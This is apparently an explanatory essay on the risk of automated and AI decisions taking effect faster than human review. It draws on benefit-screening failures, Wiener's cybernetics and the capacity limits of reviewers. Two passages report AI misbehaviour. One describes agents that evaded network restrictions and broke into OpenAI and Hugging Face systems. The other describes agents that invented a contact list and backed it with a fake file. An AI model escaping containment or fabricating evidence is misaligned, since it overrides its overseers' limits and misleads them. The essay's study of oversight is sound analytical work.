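# Could a highly capable AI become a risk by making consequential decisions at machine speed without human review?

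## What counts as a machine deciding without human review

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that an official, a clerk or an engineer would otherwise make. Banks use it to set credit limits, insurers to approve treatment, welfare agencies to stop payments and trading firms to buy and sell. Often nobody reviews the individual case. As AI systems grow more capable, organisations can give them decisions that used to need a trained person. Researchers disagree about whether the danger lies in machines deciding faster than anyone can check or in people choosing to let them do so.

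### From a claim to a stopped payment

In 2020 California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefit, was struggling with a wave of fraud in a new federal programme for the self-employed. That December it hired Pondera, an investigations firm owned by Thomson Reuters, to screen nearly 10 million claims from the pandemic. *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, reports that the screening gave claims fraud scores based on suspicious features, and that the department and Pondera set a threshold that flagged 1.1 million claims. The department then stopped payment on all of them without warning. Claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me, a service that matches a photo of the face to an identity document, or the department would close their accounts permanently. At least 600,000 of the claims turned out to be legitimate.

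The path from data to score to threshold to effect includes a recommendation, a decision and an action, which are easy to confuse. A recommendation is an output that somebody can still accept or reject, as the fraud score was. A decision settles the outcome of a case, which happened here when a claim fell on the wrong side of the threshold. An action carries out the decision, in this case by withholding a payment. Officials made one general choice, to stop everything the screening flagged, and that choice settled 1.1 million individual cases in a batch.

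A machine decides without human review, in the sense used here, when a case has an outcome before any person examines it. This covers software that applies a fixed rule as well as software that weighs someone's history. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, separates the two. Under the guidance, a shop's payment system that rejects a type of card makes no decision of its own, because a person chose in advance which cards to take. A lettings platform does make a decision when it weighs someone's rental history, payments and behaviour and then blocks the lease. The distinction helps determine which legal safeguards apply, but it matters less to the person refused, since nobody examined her case before the outcome either way.

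Software that makes recommendations can also decide a good deal. UnitedHealth's chief financial officer told reporters that AI does not determine whether the insurer approves or denies care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors and so has interests opposed to insurers', calls such statements technically true. She says the software approves simple requests and sends the others to a clinician, who may refuse them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a similar division of labour. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, a machine-learning model helps pick welfare claims for investigation, and staff decide what happens to them. The machine refuses no one in either arrangement, but it helps choose who risks refusal,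 and the insurers' software also makes approvals that no clinician reviews.

### Consequence, speed and the timing of review

A decision is consequential if it materially changes someone's money, care, liberty, access or safety, or the state of a system that others depend on. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is narrower, covering decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed it on 14 May 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The statute exempts fraud prevention and identity checks, so a mass suspension like California's would probably fall outside it. It also concerns decisions about consumers,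 which leaves out a program that reconfigures a company's servers or places trades.

Machine speed is a pace at which decisions take effect sooner than a person could understand and change them. Sometimes that means seconds or less, as in the ICO's example of a bank whose software sets a customer's credit limit in real time. Decisions can also outpace human review because there are so many of them. California's screening was a batch job that didn't need to finish in a second, but people still couldn't have kept up with it. Early in the pandemic, the department's staff could process about 2,000 claims a day by hand. At that rate, 1.1 million claims would take 550 days, and the department suspended that many within weeks of hiring its contractor. The slower manual process had also served claimants poorly. Staff had been hand-checking about 40 per cent of applications, the backlog had reached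 1.7 million claims, and a team appointed by the governor found that staff uncovered only one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer checking.

Prior review is a person's examination of a decision before it takes effect. After-the-fact review comes later, through an audit, a complaint or an appeal. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) makes the same distinction with two easily confused terms, "human involvement" for a person's part in making the decision and "human intervention" for a review that the affected person requests afterwards. An organisation has up to a month to answer such a request, and two more if the case is complex. Even a month is a long time for someone waiting on unemployment benefit. Colorado's law also grants its right to human review after an adverse outcome, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". California's claimants had only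 after-the-fact review, and they had to start it themselves.

### What a real review requires

To really review a decision, a person needs time to look at the case, evidence beyond the machine's own verdict, authority to disagree, and a way to make that disagreement change the outcome. Regulators have similar lists. The ICO asks for a trained reviewer who takes the relevant data into account and has the discretion to alter the result. It asks for this on every decision, so occasional spot checks do not count. Colorado requires a reviewer who considers the available primary evidence and does not "default to the system output". This guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Neither list specifies how long a reviewer should have for each case, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes available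 time among the organisational conditions for oversight. It also makes intervention depend on the reviewer having enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it.

An organisation can appoint an approver who has none of this. Imagine a benefits officer who must clear 400 flagged claims in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. Her screen shows the score and a short summary, but the claimant's documents are in another system. She needs a supervisor's consent to depart from the score, and the payment system already stopped the money last night. When she clicks "approve", the file records a human decision.

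Real arrangements are seldom that bad in every respect, but milder versions are easy to find. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, the technology executive Tony Bader describes recruiters and credit officers who approve choices after software has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, an automated tool gathers and summarises medical records before disability claims are decided, so reviewers depend heavily on what it collects. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the department counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in the 2021 fiscal year and over 329,000 in 2026. The department says there is no evidence that the tool is to blame, and the fact that errors rose as automation expanded does not prove that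 it is.

Organisations also have a legal reason to keep a nominal human in the process. Some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing*, so an organisation that includes a person at some stage may escape the corresponding duties. They use "humanwashing" to mean talk of a "human in the loop" who has no evident effect on the decision. Gaube and colleagues consider the worst outcome to be an overseer who is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to do it.

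### Rules, scores and agents

Three kinds of system make decisions without human review, and they differ most in how they treat an unusual case. One such case is a jobseeker who misses an appointment because she has fled a violent home.

A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote down in advance. It counts a missed appointment unless someone thought to write an exception. Legislators often give officials discretion for this reason. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, describes discretion as a way to fit outcomes to a person's unique circumstances. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers collect demerits for missed obligations and can eventually lose their payments. In April 2022 parliament changed the law so that officials had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling payments,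 but the computer system went on cancelling them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found the cancellations unlawful, and the news agency AAP put the number of people affected by July 2024 at 964. The framework did provide for an official to judge whether someone had a reasonable excuse, but it had no step for considering whether cancellation was right for that person, as the new law required.

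A statistical scoring model uses patterns in past cases to estimate, for example, the chance of fraud or default. It has no rule against the jobseeker and no category for her. It receives data showing a new address, a gap in contact and perhaps a changed bank account, and her score rises if those features were associated with fraud in the past. Her explanation doesn't affect the score unless the designers found a way to turn it into data. Groups can be harmed in the same way. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, said that the British department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants.

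An AI agent uses tools to carry out a series of actions. Current agents run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. An agent could read the jobseeker's letter, look up the rules on reasonable excuses, ask for a supporting document and restore her payment, which neither of the older kinds of system can do. It could also misread the letter, accept a forged one or take an unforeseen step, and then write a plausible justification for what it did. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving more agency to systems that are already opaque and probabilistic can bring new kinds of anomaly. A rule fails the same way each time, so an auditor who finds one bad case can usually find the rest, but an agent's mistakes may be harder to group.

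As the ICO notes, automated decision-making need not involve AI, and many of its best-known failures came from simple rules. These include the Australian cancellations and Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically. A royal commission traced Robodebt's harm in part to the removal of the human element. Such cases are good evidence of what happens when nobody checks, but they are only indirect evidence about highly capable AI, which might have noticed that something was wrong with a case, or might have gone wrong in ways that no fixed rule could.

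### Who does what

The developer builds a system, and the deployer puts it to use and sets what it may decide. The reviewer examines decisions on the deployer's behalf, and the affected person is subject to them. In California the contractor supplied the screening and the department deployed it, but effectively no one reviewed the decisions beforehand. Responsibilities can also be divided between organisations, or one organisation can hold two roles. In Australia one department was responsible for the policy on cancellations while another agency, Services Australia, delivered the payments, and a bank that writes its own credit model is both developer and deployer. Colorado's law requires developers to tell deployers about a system's known limitations, and deployers to explain an adverse outcome to the affected person within 30 days. An agency that buys a system from outside still has its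 own obligations, according to the Ombudsman's guide.

A "highly capable" system can do whole tasks that would otherwise need a trained person, in many fields, without step-by-step direction. Health insurance gives some idea of how far organisations now let software run by itself. TechTarget describes generative models that draft submissions and handle multistep appeals. Sutter's firm and a national insurer process some radiology requests without human involvement on either side. Answers come back within an hour, and Sutter puts the success rate at 92 per cent, but the arrangement has not yet spread beyond radiology.

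A system's capability is separate from its permission to act. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish capability from autonomy and from access to the outside world, and they observe that even limited systems can be hard to control at sufficient scale or when connected to consequential decisions. A crude rule connected to a payment system can stop a million people's benefits, which a far more capable model cannot do if it only drafts advice.

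There are roughly four views on where the danger lies. Some people hold that speed defeats human control, because a mistake can take effect and spread before anyone can stop it. Others think the main harm is wrongly denying people what they are entitled to, on a scale no human office could match. Others disagree with both views and insist that software does not deploy itself, so the people who choose to let it act unchecked remain responsible for what it does. And some argue that certain decisions are safer without human review, since a person would be slower, less consistent or too late.

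## The view that speed defeats human control

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, made this argument in a December 1959 lecture that *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. He allowed that people might eventually understand any such machine. But machines do some things far faster than people can, so he worried that people might understand what a machine did only long after it had finished, when their criticism could no longer help. He compared them to a driver who reacts to a wall after the car has hit it.

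On this view, a machine can act too fast for people to control without being cleverer than they are. Wiener said that machines often outdo people at a task without exceeding human intelligence in any way. His main example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of practice, though it was still clumsy in the endgame. (Samuel published a rebuttal to Wiener later that year.) The argument therefore applies to a crude fraud filter as well as a highly capable AI. Wiener thought learning makes the problem worse, because when a program adjusts its own strategy, its designers know less about how it reaches its conclusions.

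### A switch is not enough

In a chapter added for the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener argued that people can use an off switch well only if they know when the moment of danger has come, and that having built the machine does not guarantee they will know. In the *Science* article he compared this problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but the patient still falls because the brain doesn't receive information about their position.

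Wiener also retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. In the fuller version in *Cybernetics*, the boy breaks the broom in two, and both halves go on fetching water, so his hasty intervention makes the flood worse.

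Wiener's other example is a factory owner who programs a bottle plant for maximum output and goes bankrupt, because six months of unsaleable bottles pile up before he learns that he should have stopped production. Everything in the factory moves slowly enough to see, but the owner gets news about demand much more slowly than the plant makes bottles.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

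1. The machine acts faster than the people responsible for it can understand what it is doing.
2. To control a machine while it runs, a person must find out that something is wrong while there is still time to change the outcome.
3. The machine's effects pile up, or become irreversible, before anyone finds out.
4. The purpose that people gave the machine may differ from what they actually want.
5. So people who rely on stepping in when something goes wrong may step in too late.

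The second premise is close to a definition of control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes meaningful control as the ability to make informed choices in adequate time, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires that intervention can still alter the outcome. The other three premises are factual and can be true of one system and false of another. Speed is easy to measure. Whether the effects are reversible depends on what the deployer has connected the system to. An agency can restore a stopped payment, though perhaps not before the claimant has missed the rent, but nobody can restore a deleted database that had no backup.

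The fourth premise deserves more attention than it gets. In *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017), the journalist Doug Hill calls speed the most basic reason for Wiener's worry. Wiener called the mismatch in pace between people and machines "one of the chief causes" of danger, but his stories depend just as much on magic that grants a wish exactly as worded. Speed does no harm when a machine does what people want. It makes an existing fault more harmful, which is why Wiener's practical advice was to be quite sure of the machine's purpose before starting anything that nobody can interrupt.

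### How much happens before anyone can stop it

The size of the problem comes from a simple multiplication:

actions taken before a stop = action rate × (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

Suppose an AI agent that makes 50 changes a second to customers' accounts starts making them wrongly. An alarm goes off after one minute. An engineer needs 10 minutes to work out what is happening and another 2 minutes to shut the agent down. In those 13 minutes, the agent makes 39,000 changes.

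A faster switch would not help much, because the agent would still make 33,000 changes even if the engineer could stop it instantly. If she stopped it as soon as the alarm sounded, without first working out the cause, it would make 9,000. This is the reasoning behind automatic rules such as the circuit breakers that pause stock markets. Such rules produce some false alarms, and a stop can itself do damage when other people depend on the system.

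The formula also explains the bottle factory. At one bottle a second, day and night, a six-month delay produces almost 16 million bottles. Speed matters only in relation to the delay, so a slow machine with slow feedback can do more harm than a fast one that is closely watched. The formula gives the number of actions, only some of which may be harmful. If one in a hundred of the agent's changes was wrong, 39,000 changes would include 390 errors, but errors that rare would probably take much longer than a minute to set off an alarm.

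People may need more than ten minutes to understand a fault. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only in July, during an audit. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that one case does not establish a typical delay, but it shows that a well-staffed laboratory with full access to its own systems can take two months to understand a problem after first noticing signs of it.

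People can also be slow to intervene after they have understood a fault. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name, which the rest took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days while people told them repeatedly that there was no list. Although the observers understood the fault, each agent spent more than eight hours searching before a person ended the search.

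### More decisions than reviewers

The delay formula describes people who watch a running system for trouble. Review before decisions take effect is also limited by how many hours reviewers have. If an organisation makes a million decisions a day and a person spends five minutes on each, the reviews take 5 million minutes, or about 83,000 hours. At eight hours a day, that would require about 10,400 full-time reviewers. Reviewing a random 1 percent would require about 104.

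An organisation can afford to have people check a 1 percent sample of its AI's decisions. This gives managers a good estimate of the error rate and may warn them early that something has broken, but it doesn't help most of the people whose cases were decided wrongly. If the AI makes a million decisions a day and 1 percent are wrong, the sample will contain about 100 of the 10,000 errors, and the other 9,900 will go through.

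The organisation could send people only the doubtful cases, but these may still be a large share of the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, the first needed human review of 29.6 percent of its work and the second 39.2 percent. At a million decisions a day and five minutes per review, the organisation would need roughly 3,100 reviewers for the first system and 4,100 for the second, and about a quarter of the work would still be unreliable.

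The remaining way to need fewer reviewers is to review faster. If each reviewer spent 72 seconds on a claim, like the benefits officer imagined earlier, the number needed would fall to 2,500. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on the effects of shorter review times among patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

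In Naito's model, human review is real only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the reviewer's time for each, and C is the total reviewing time available. He shows that if the workload grows by a steady percentage each year while an institution adds the same number of reviewers each year, the workload must eventually exceed their capacity. With capacity otherwise fixed and the workload growing at 30 percent a year, doubling the staff delays that point by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the workload by 95 percent delays it by 11.4 years. The outcome changes only if the workload grows more slowly or the staff grows by as large a percentage as the workload.

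Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits it to fields where anyone may submit work, such as patents and court filings. Submissions in these fields can grow abruptly. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. By contrast, the managers of a hospital with a fixed caseload, or of a company that chooses how many AI agents to run, can keep the volume within what their reviewers can handle.

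Another way around the limit is to have AI check AI. Naito objects that a fallible checker needs checking too. As a general objection, this seems too strong, because people can measure how often a checker fails by testing it on cases with known answers, without repeating all its work. The objection is stronger when the checker and the system it checks use the same model, because their errors may then be correlated. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

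### Uncontainable, unstoppable or undetectable

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, extended the argument from operators to regulators. In *Move Fast and Break Things* (2020), he argues that speed may make some harms impossible to contain, stop or detect, and gives an example of each. Like Wiener, he thinks the problem comes more from fast processing than from anything that deserves to be called intelligence.

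Harm cannot be contained when it spreads faster than anyone can limit it. A court in one country can ban a document, but copies reach every other country almost at once. Chesterman uses high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, as an example of harm that people may be unable to stop. One firm spent $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New Jersey to save three milliseconds, which suggests how little time this kind of trading leaves for human judgement.

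Undetectable harm is the least obvious of the three. Suppose two shops use software that instantly matches a rival's prices. Neither shop gains by cutting a price, because the other matches the cut before any customers switch, and the programs may end up raising prices together. Customers then pay more, as they would under a cartel, but nobody at either shop has agreed to anything, so a competition authority has no discussions of price-fixing to find. In the delay formula, the time to notice may be infinite.

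Chesterman's cases are weaker evidence of machines escaping control than his three adjectives suggest. He cites a study of Twitter which found that people, not automated accounts, were responsible for false news spreading faster than true news. The poster sellers whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with fixing prices by algorithm had first agreed among themselves to fix them. Even in the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, he concludes that the software did what a dishonest trader had instructed it to do. He takes these episodes as signs of what faster and more autonomous systems could do, which is a fair but more modest reading.

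### Oversight saturation

When many AI agents work together, the limits of delay and volume combine. Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation, meaning that the agents' activity overwhelms their supervisors' attention. If one supervisor oversees ten agents that each ask for approval six times an hour, she has a minute for each request. With twenty agents she has thirty seconds, and the work takes longer to understand because the number of pairs of agents that might be passing tasks to each other has risen from 45 to 190. Reid and colleagues point out that the explanation for a decision may then be spread across several agents' records, with no single log that holds all of it.

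The supervisor seldom says that she can no longer keep up. According to Reid and colleagues, people in her position start to trust the output and approve it by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they would need to judge it. Because approvals still arrive on time, the overload can last a long while before a failure reveals it. The researchers suggest slipping known errors into the requests to see whether reviewers catch them, and setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When requests exceed that load, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

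Their report is an analytical framework and does not measure how common saturation is. Its account of how attention fails draws on older research into automation. There is less doubt about the mismatch in pace. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also finds that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

### Making the machine wait

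A simple objection is that nobody has to let a machine run at full speed. A computer can be programmed to wait for permission, and many are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people need not approve every action, because limits on what a system may do without further authorisation can keep its activity within bounds that people can assess.

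The objection is right that a machine can be made to wait for human approval. Wiener's first premise then depends on how people set machines up, and the danger depends on how much is lost by waiting. If a person must spend five minutes approving each action, an agent capable of 180,000 actions an hour completes only 12. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work by itself.

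A less demanding arrangement is to hold each action in a queue for a fixed time and let it through unless somebody objects. With a 13-minute hold, the agent in the earlier example would still make 50 changes a second after the initial delay, and an engineer who needed 13 minutes to stop it could cancel all 39,000 before any took effect. But this works only if someone can see the fault while the changes are still in the queue. Wrongful denials often come to light when the person refused complains, which she can't do until the decision reaches her. A delay also doesn't work when an action has to happen immediately, as with a trade at the current price.

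Waiting also harms other people, as California's backlog of hand-checked claims showed. A firm that waits may lose business to one that doesn't, unless every firm has to wait. Chesterman describes proposals to make everyone wait, including a stock exchange that would execute trades in batches every tenth of a second and a 12-hour delay on price changes in some online marketplaces. Batching would reduce the reward for being fastest but leave no time for human review, while the 12-hour delay would allow it. Chesterman considers slowing machines down unsustainable, partly because processing power will keep increasing. That doesn't quite follow, since a faster chip can't make an exchange clear trades sooner than its rules allow, and pressure to relax those rules is a more serious threat to the delays.

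Frequent pauses can also undermine human review. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore recommends pausing only where human judgement would materially affect the outcome, and letting routine work proceed. Someone must then decide beforehand which actions are routine, but Mitchell and colleagues note that developers cannot list everything a flexible agent might do, and a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that an emergency switch or a rollback may not help when an action is irreversible. A deployer who does not require approval for such an action may therefore have no later chance to stop it.

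## The view that the main harm is wrongful denial on a large scale

People who hold this view worry more about how many people one mistake affects than about how fast a machine acts. A caseworker who misreads a rule misapplies it only in the cases she handles, but if a programmer miscodes the same rule, the error affects everyone the rule covers, in every office, until someone corrects the code.

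The legal scholar Danielle Citron made this case in *Technological Due Process* in 2008. She reports that between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women. A few errors gave food stamps to students who didn't qualify. In all, the system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

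Colorado's system kept making mistakes that people already knew about, whereas Wiener feared that people would understand a machine's mistakes too late. A newspaper reported the cancer patients' problem in May 2005, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007. Caseworkers knew about many of the faults and entered false data to get around them, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. Caseworkers also issued the final decisions, so the system had human reviewers of a sort.

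Citron argues that the usual legal protections don't fit this kind of mistake. In American law, a person who loses a benefit can ask for a hearing, and the public can comment on a general rule before an agency adopts it. A programmer who miscodes a rule in effect makes a new one without public comment. A hearing might expose the error, but only if someone pays an expert to examine the code. Courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its value, and the cost looks far too high when the case concerns one claimant's food stamps, even though finding the error would help everyone it had affected.

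*Inescapable AI*, a report by the American nonprofit TechTonic Justice, estimates that AI helps decide some basic part of life for essentially all 92 million Americans with incomes below twice the poverty line, including 73 million in Medicaid. The report defines AI broadly and counts everyone exposed to such decisions, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on how many people errors could harm than to an estimate of how many they do harm.

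### Where to set the threshold

Software can also refuse entitled people when its programmers have made no mistake. If it gives each applicant a risk score, the deployer must choose the score at which it refuses. Suppose a million entitled people and 20,000 ineligible people apply for a benefit, and the results look like this:

| Refuse at a risk score of | Entitled people refused | Ineligible people accepted |
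|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| 80 or more | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| 70 or more | 60,000 | 3,000 |

Moving the threshold from 80 to 70 prevents 3,000 wrongful grants and causes 40,000 wrongful denials. A more accurate score could reduce both, but as long as the two groups' scores overlap, someone has to decide how to trade one error against the other. A threshold of 90 gives the fewest errors in total, so an agency that thought the two errors equally bad would pick it. One that cared only about wrongful grants would pick 70 or refuse everyone.

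Deployers have reasons to lean towards the stricter end. Wrongful denials are harder for an auditor to find than wrongful grants, because they leave a closed file rather than a payment in the accounts. In SNAP, the American food-aid programme, the government judges each state by its payment error rate, which is its overpayments plus its underpayments, divided by the benefits it pays. If a household should get $300 and gets $400, the state has made a $100 error. The rate leaves out wrongful denials, so wrongly refusing that household altogether would add nothing to the state's errors. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, points out that a state could score zero by denying every application. From October 2027, states with high error rates will have to pay up to 15 percent of the benefits themselves.

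States have an incentive to refuse eligible people whose circumstances are hard to verify, but not those whose benefits are easy to get right. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) shows that enrolling a household lowers the state's error rate whenever the expected error, as a share of that household's benefit, is below the current rate. A state with a 10 percent error rate would lower it by enrolling a pensioner whose benefit it expects to get wrong by 2 percent, and raise it by enrolling a casual worker whose income changes every week and whose expected error is 20 percent.

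It is less clear that states have acted on it. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, and FRAC blames states for refusing eligible people or driving them away. But Corinth found that states with stronger incentives to cut their error rates did not lose more households than the others. That doesn't rule out the possibility that the incentives affected all states similarly. The same law also tightened work requirements, which may explain part of the decline.

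An agency can also use the threshold to control its budget. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025), in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, describe the algorithms that decide who gets Medicaid-funded care at home as a way to adjust spending. They obtained minutes from Nebraska in which consultants offered to change the algorithm so that fewer current recipients would qualify, if the state wished. They also found that five states' algorithms gave significantly different results for the same person under the same federal requirement. By contrast, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in benefits software mostly to mistake or inattention. The difference affects any count of wrongful denials. Colorado's software departed from a law that said who qualified, but where a state can move the threshold to suit its budget, people may reasonably disagree about who was wrongly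 refused.

### Refusing the right person

Systems that check a person's identity or recorded status before letting them use a service can shut out someone whose entitlement nobody disputes. A face check, for example, scores the similarity between a new photograph and a stored one, and the deployer sets the score required to pass. Raising that threshold keeps out more impostors, but it also rejects more genuine customers, such as those whose stored photograph is ten years old. Fingerprint readers can also reject people whose work has worn down their prints.

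Record matching can also fail when two agencies spell a name differently or two people share one. The American No Fly programme, as Citron describes it, compares passengers' names with a watch list, and some travellers have missed flights as a result. If a failed check automatically suspends an account, the owner often has to prove her identity to reopen it, as California's claimants did, and that second check may fail too.

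Marie Noon's case is a recent example of an inaccurate record. Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan with a rare form of inflammatory arthritis, applied for Medicaid in August 2025 after losing her private insurance. She qualified under a programme for disabled people who work. According to NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, an investigation by KFF Health News, the state's computer system did not register her disability, applied the wrong income formula and found that she earned too much. Her lawyer says the state already had all the information it needed. Noon paid hundreds of dollars for medicines and saw her doctor less often until the state approved her in January.

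The state and Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the system, deny systemic fault. The legal charity that helped Noon receives perhaps two or three calls a month about similar refusals. Those calls suggest she wasn't alone, but they give little indication of how many people were refused and never called.

### What appeals leave behind

Suppose the agency in the table chooses a threshold of 80 and so refuses 2 percent of its million entitled applicants:

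- 20,000 entitled people receive a refusal.
- A tenth of them, 2,000 people, appeal.
- 80 percent of those, 1,600 people, win.
- The other 18,400 stay excluded.

Appeals have corrected 8 percent of the wrongful denials. Better hearings would not help much, because even if every appeal succeeded, 18,000 people would remain wrongly denied. Doubling the number who appeal would do more, but would still leave 16,800. An agency that wants to correct its mistakes therefore has to look for them itself, for instance by re-examining a random sample of refusals.

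People have many reasons not to appeal. Citron argues that notices that don't explain a decision discourage some people from asking for a hearing and make the hearing less useful to those who do. Noon said she often wanted to give up, even though she had a lawyer. Osman and colleagues point out that a successful appeal doesn't change the algorithm, so the next person with the same problem has to appeal too.

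The 80 percent describes only the people who appealed, and people with strong cases, good documents or a lawyer are more likely to appeal. The system in this example wrongly refused 2 percent of entitled applicants. It also correctly refused 14,000 ineligible people, so 59 percent of all its refusals were wrong. If 1,000 of the ineligible people had also appealed and lost, the share of appeals won would have dropped to 53 percent without any change in the software. A low share of successful appeals can be just as misleading. Citron says that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right. If they do, they will uphold some of its mistakes.

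### When every door uses the same lock

A person wrongly refused by one organisation can sometimes try another, but this helps only if the second doesn't make the same mistake. When many organisations rely on the same or similar software, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, they tend to make the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even when it is the more accurate choice for each member acting alone. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) examined what happens to individuals when models share components, and found mixed results that depended largely on how developers adapted the shared model to each task.

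*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers that used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model used their play to decide whether to recommend them. Employers usually rejected, without further review, the people it didn't recommend. On average the models turned down 41.8 percent of applications. If every position had that rejection rate and the outcomes were independent, about 3 percent of people applying to four positions would be turned down for all four. The actual figure was 10 percent. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were turned down for all ten. The excess remained after the researchers accounted for differences in rejection rates between positions.

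Some employers used the same model, although few people applied to two of them. More often, the models differed but gave similar weight to the same game results, which pymetrics kept and reused for 330 days. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But people would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of getting no recommendation below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

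This is good evidence that the same applicants tend to be refused by more than one employer, but weaker evidence that those refusals are wrong. The study did not test whether the games predict who will do a job well, and employers who judged applicants separately would also tend to agree about the weakest ones. The study compared its results with an earlier experiment, in which 83,000 applications to 108 large firms showed no excess of shared refusals. But those applicants were fictitious and their résumés were made about equally appealing, which removes one of the main reasons real employers might agree.

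Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. The runner-up at one firm may well be first choice at the next. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when it comes from a single algorithm.

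This is a strong reply for hiring, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed, and most benefits don't work that way. A benefits agency is supposed to accept everyone who qualifies, so a wrongful refusal doesn't free a place for someone else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm does exclude more people when every organisation accepts anyone above a set score. They consider that case irrelevant to hiring because it assumes there are more jobs to fill when organisations use different algorithms, but it is a fair description of Medicaid. Even without a shared algorithm, a claimant has fewer options than a job applicant, because there is usually only one agency to apply to.

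### Omega Young's appeal

In November 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, announced a contract worth more than a billion dollars for a group of companies led by IBM to handle applications for Medicaid, food stamps and cash assistance. The state replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres, as Virginia Eubanks explains in NPR's *'Automating Inequality'* (2018), an interview about her book of that name. Applicants faxed their documents to a centre in Marion. The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?* reports that so many documents disappeared that advocates called it "the black hole in Marion", and that one page too dark to read could make a whole application fail.

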